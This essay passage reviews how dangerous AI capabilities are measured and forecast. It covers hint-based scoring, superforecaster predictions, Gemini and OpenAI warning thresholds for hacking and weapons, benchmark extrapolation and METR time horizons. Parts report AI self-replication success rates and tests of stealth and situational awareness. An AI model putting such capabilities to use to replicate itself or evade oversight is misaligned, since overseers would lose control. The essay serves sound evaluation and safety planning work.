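Later evaluations have mostly kept Phuong's idea of measuring how much help a model needs, but dropped the conversion into probabilities. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, describes two simulated networks that a model must break into. OpenAI ran each test with no help, then with a rough plan of attack, and then with part of the code needed to carry it out. None of the five models broke into either network with no help or with just the plan. With the code, o3 and o4-mini broke into both, and the older o1 and o3-mini broke into only the easier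 one.

That scale has only three levels, but it separated models that all scored zero unaided, and it didn't need an expert to judge every step. OpenAI also counted milestones and called them "only a rough measure of progress", partly because its software couldn't detect some of them. The company concluded that the models did not pose a high risk and expected later ones to do better. Later models have done better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the OpenAI model completed seven of 11 long, multi-stage attack scenarios. These scenarios were different, so we can't use the result to determine how much warning the 2025 test gave.

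*TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating research agents, provides a finer scale. It gives an agent the opening part of a known solution and measures the smallest share that lets the agent finish reliably, for instance 90% of the time. On 50 hard questions, two agents each succeeded 4% of the time unaided, but one needed 22% of the solution and the other 35%. This measure is close to what Phuong wanted, and it adds no fixed penalty for a routine step.

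The method assumes that more help is better. *Hint Tuning* (2026) tested this by giving a model increasingly long portions of another model's reasoning. On 68–75% of the problems, success did not rise steadily with the amount of reasoning supplied, and extra material sometimes distracted the model. An agent that succeeds with 20% of a solution might therefore fail with 30%, so the smallest share it needs to succeed is a less stable measure than it sounds.

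The kind of help matters too. In *ASI-Bench*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents progressively less guidance on 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields. The 18 combinations of model and agent software scored an average of 50.91 with a full procedure to follow, 29.10 when told only which method to use, and 26.62 when they had to choose the method themselves. Nearly all of the loss came from having to turn a method into a working procedure.

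Guidance can also hide differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both scored about 72 when given the full procedure. Without guidance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 40.70. The Claude figures come from a single run.

Hints can also help explain why a model fails. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) used them to separate what a model "does not think to" do from what it cannot do. The test gave three Claude 5.5 models a faulty physics simulator and asked them to estimate quantities with a range of uncertainty. Telling them to widen their ranges changed nothing. Telling them a successful strategy halved their typical error, but their ranges also shrank and still missed the true value too often. The models could use the strategy but still couldn't judge how accurate their estimates were.

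Sometimes a small hint greatly improves a model's performance. In *Memphis* (2026), an agent working on a simulated project to make lamps averaged 1.0 lamp per trial on its own and 9.2 after a hint about where to buy parts, who could wire them and which stands to use. A person who wants to misuse a model can also give it hints, so for threats of that kind, success with a little human help may already be dangerous, even if the model's unaided score is still close to zero.

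## Can forecasters say when a capability will arrive?

The bit scores gave Phuong's team too few data points for a trend line, but Google DeepMind also hired eight superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, according to *DeepMind*, a forum post about the team's paper (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Phuong said in her talk that the superforecasters predicted in late 2023 when frontier models, the most capable of their time, would reach certain critical capability levels. She summarised their answers as 2025 or 2027 for some of the levels.

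### What did the forecasters predict?

According to Stein-Perlman, the most notable predictions were about when models would cross some of the evaluation thresholds. Models should cross these thresholds before they reach a critical level, because the tests are meant to give early warning. A forecaster could therefore sensibly expect a warning about hacking in 2025 and a real danger in 2027.

The timing makes it harder to tell which target Phuong's dates refer to. Google DeepMind published its first critical levels in May 2024, months after the exercise, so the forecasters can't have worked from the published definitions, though they may have seen drafts. If Phuong's date for the exercise is right, they also made their predictions before her team tested Gemini 1.0 in January 2024.

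Listwan (2024), in *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, a personal blog post, gives more detail on three questions, all about tests:

- The forecasters thought it more likely than not that an AI system would solve all of DeepMind's Capture the Flag challenges by the end of 2025.
- They gave a chance of over 50% that AI would complete half of the self-proliferation tasks by the end of 2025, and over 75% by the end of 2026.
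- For half of the self-reasoning tasks, the median date was in 2025.

This fits Stein-Perlman's description, although there may have been separate questions about critical levels.

Listwan calls the forecasters "experts" and sometimes reads a 50% probability as meaning that half of them agree. The caption on his hacking chart describes an aggregated forecast, so the 50% is the group's combined probability. The difference could matter in a group of only eight. Four people who are sure of 2025 and four who are sure of 2035 can produce the same combined probability as eight who each give 2025 a 50% chance, but the first group has a serious disagreement worth investigating. Neither Listwan nor Phuong gives the individual forecasts, and Phuong doesn't say which critical levels got the 2025 date.

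### What a date adds to a test score

Forecasters can consider capabilities that nobody has built a test for. Phuong's hacking suite lacked very difficult challenges, so no score on it could show that a model was ready for a serious attack. Forecasters can still estimate when a model will be ready by looking at general progress, spending on computing power and the parts of an attack that people find hard.

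Planners can also use a forecast to decide when to start preparing. Suppose a safety measure takes 18 months to build, and forecasters see a 25% chance that a model will reach the critical level within that time. A company that tolerates only a 5% chance of being late should already have started, even if the median date is years away. The early end of the distribution is therefore more useful here than the median, but a summary such as "2025 or 2027" leaves it out.

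Evaluators can also ask forecasters in advance how a test result would change their estimates. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a survey about whether AI would speed up AI research. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When they assumed certain evaluation results, the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' more than doubled, to 18%. An evaluator who knows this before running the test has a better idea of whom the result will persuade.

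These forecasting methods work only for threats that somebody has thought to ask about. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart point out that no method exists for predicting when models will be able to exploit a threat that evaluators overlooked. In another paper, they argue that tests of current systems can't predict sudden progress. A forecaster can estimate the probability of a sudden jump, but has little past data to base it on.

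Forecasts also need exact rules for deciding what happened. The record of Google's models shows how much can depend on those rules.

### Which levels have Gemini models reached?

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the warning threshold for cyber-attacks. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version built for longer reasoning, crossed that threshold and the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for these weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro, assessed in November 2025, crossed the cyber warning threshold but did not reach any critical level.

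The superforecasters' 2025 date was about right for hacking and weapons if it referred to warning thresholds, but too early for Google's models if it referred to critical levels. Phuong and Stein-Perlman describe the forecast differently, so whether it looks good or bad depends on whose description is correct.

The thresholds have also changed since 2023. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of the critical levels to focus on the most serious threats. Deep Think had crossed the old weapons warning threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a benchmark of biology laboratory skills but did not cross the new threshold. Google considers the new threshold better calibrated to real-world harm, and it may well be. But a forecast of a weapons warning in 2025 would be correct under the old definition and wrong under the new one.

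Phuong also spoke of frontier models in general, including other companies' models. OpenAI raised its risk level for the same kinds of weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025, according to a review of that year's forecasts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model can qualify as "high" by giving anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating such a threat. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seemed to meet this standard. Google's critical level instead requires a model to give actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A 2025 date for weapons is therefore defensible if OpenAI's models and definitions count.

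The three forecasts that Listwan reports ought to be easier to judge, because they concern particular tests. In practice, Google's published results don't settle any of them:

- **Hacking.** The hardest of the 2024 challenges were still too difficult for Gemini 2.5. By November 2025 Google had retired its older cyber tests in favour of a newer benchmark, on which Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version and none of the 13 in the second. The forecast was also about any AI system, so a Gemini failure would not have been enough to prove it wrong.
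- **Self-proliferation.** Google stopped reporting these results. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on the institute's own self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. That makes the forecast look reasonable, but the tests are different, and an average success rate is not the same as the share of tasks that a model can complete.
- **Self-reasoning.** Google replaced these tasks with new tests of situational awareness and stealth. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of 11 and one of four, which tells us little about the original tasks.

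Outsiders could still settle the self-proliferation question by running the public tasks on models from 2025, at least for those ten tasks.

As of December 2026, it is too early to judge the forecasts for 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro again crossed the cyber warning threshold without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page that tracks changes in company documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some components. Later that month, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced Google's strongest model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* and described its cyber-security capabilities as state of the art. That is a product announcement, not a finding about a critical level, but a 2027 date for hacking doesn't look far-fetched.

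Even with perfect records, we would not learn much about the skill of these eight forecasters. A forecaster who gives a median date thinks the event has an even chance of coming later, so events should come after about half of a good forecaster's median dates. Judging whether the probabilities were accurate would take dozens of questions, preferably on subjects that don't all depend on the same general progress in AI.

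### Extrapolating from benchmarks

A forecaster can also fit a curve to past scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six ways to do this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). Pimpale and Højmark had earlier tested Phuong's estimates, and several of the team worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

Two of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or from the computing power used to train it. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability, then used that to predict the score. The team tried all six on past results from 38 models. They chose the method that uses release date to predict a model's Elo rating, then uses that rating to predict the benchmark score, partly because the data were easy to get. Elo is a rating system borrowed from chess, and the ratings come from Chatbot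 Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

The method assumes that the best models' Elo ratings rise in a straight line over time, and that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as Elo rises. In its simplest form, the curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × Elo)),

where a and b are fitted to past models. Scores on such a curve rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. With Elo rising steadily, going from 1% to 10% takes as long as going from 50% to about 92%. A developer who sees a score of 10% after a long period near zero may therefore have much less time than the earlier scores suggest.

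In February 2025, Apollo Research published forecasts of January 2026 scores on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench uses machine-learning research problems, with a score of 1.0 representing the level of human experts. Apollo made separate forecasts for agents with little elicitation and for the best agents anyone had built. Epoch AI's review gives the scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions from a survey of 421 people by the website AI Digest.

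| Benchmark | Apollo: little elicitation | Apollo: best agents | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best software agents scored 81%, six points below the forecast of 87%. The forecast of 54% for simpler agents was probably much too low. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best agent software added almost 40% to the average success rate on SWE-bench, but that basic agents had since begun to catch up. If the gap has narrowed, simple agents should score well above 54%.

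Apollo's forecast and the survey's were both far too low on Cybench, the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI suggests that many survey respondents failed to extrapolate the existing trend, and that some expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The first explanation can't apply to Apollo, whose method was extrapolation. Apollo's forecast was more likely too low because few people had yet tried hard to get good results on Cybench, so even its "best agent" data came from agents with limited elicitation. Apollo had also warned that its method didn't account for models that use more computing power while answering, which was becoming a major source of progress.

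Apollo's central forecast was that agents would reach expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 about a year before the central date, though only on five of the seven tasks. But Google reported that the model was substantially below the warning threshold for machine-learning research. A company evidently can't work out when its own warning will trigger just from a forecast of when a model will match experts on a benchmark.

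### Do forecasters usually expect too little?

Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast whether OpenAI's risk levels would rise in 2025. The median forecast was a 60% chance for cyber-security, 65% for autonomy and 30% for weapons, and all three levels rose. A fourth question, about persuasion, cannot be scored because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April. Although half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, the group still underestimated the chance that the level for weapons, arguably the most serious risk, would rise.

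The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found a larger error in a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts thought that AI would not match a top team of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. The institute also found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three general benchmarks up to June 2025, with superforecasters underestimating it more.

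One reason for caution about DeepMind's exercise is that superforecasters earn their reputation largely on questions where the world changes slowly, and a habit of expecting little change may make their AI forecasts less accurate. The eight forecasters DeepMind hired still gave short timelines.

Some predictions have been too bold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which meant by September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of public forecasts, marks this prediction as false. He was predicting how people would use AI at work, which can lag behind what a model can do in a test. Test performance is more relevant for early warning, and forecasters' larger errors about it have mostly been underestimates.

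### The length of tasks

Forecasters can also extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Because the tasks range from very short to very long, a model that fails all the long ones still gets a useful score. Phuong counted bits of expert help for the same reason, but measuring a time horizon doesn't require an expert to guide the agent.

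UK AISI applied this method to its hacking tasks. The time horizon was under ten minutes in early 2023 and had passed an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated that the horizon doubled at least every eight months or so. On software tasks that take a person at least an hour, the success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

Suppose a serious attack takes an expert 40 hours, and models could handle one-hour tasks in July 2025. Reaching 40 hours takes a little over five doublings, which would happen around January 2029 if each doubling takes eight months, or around April 2027 if each takes four. The trend gives a definite date only if the pace holds, and forecasters have to estimate that pace from a small amount of data.

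Forecasters have recently had to revise their estimates of that pace. In mid-January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence published a forecast of the time horizon on software tasks, which its author considered clearly too conservative by early March. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when an AI will be so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group moved its median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had published a new version of its measurements.

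Someone also has to decide which time horizon corresponds to a critical level. A 50% success rate on week-long tasks could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly but too low for one who gets a single chance. Tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring may also be easier than a real attack of the same length, in which defenders can respond.
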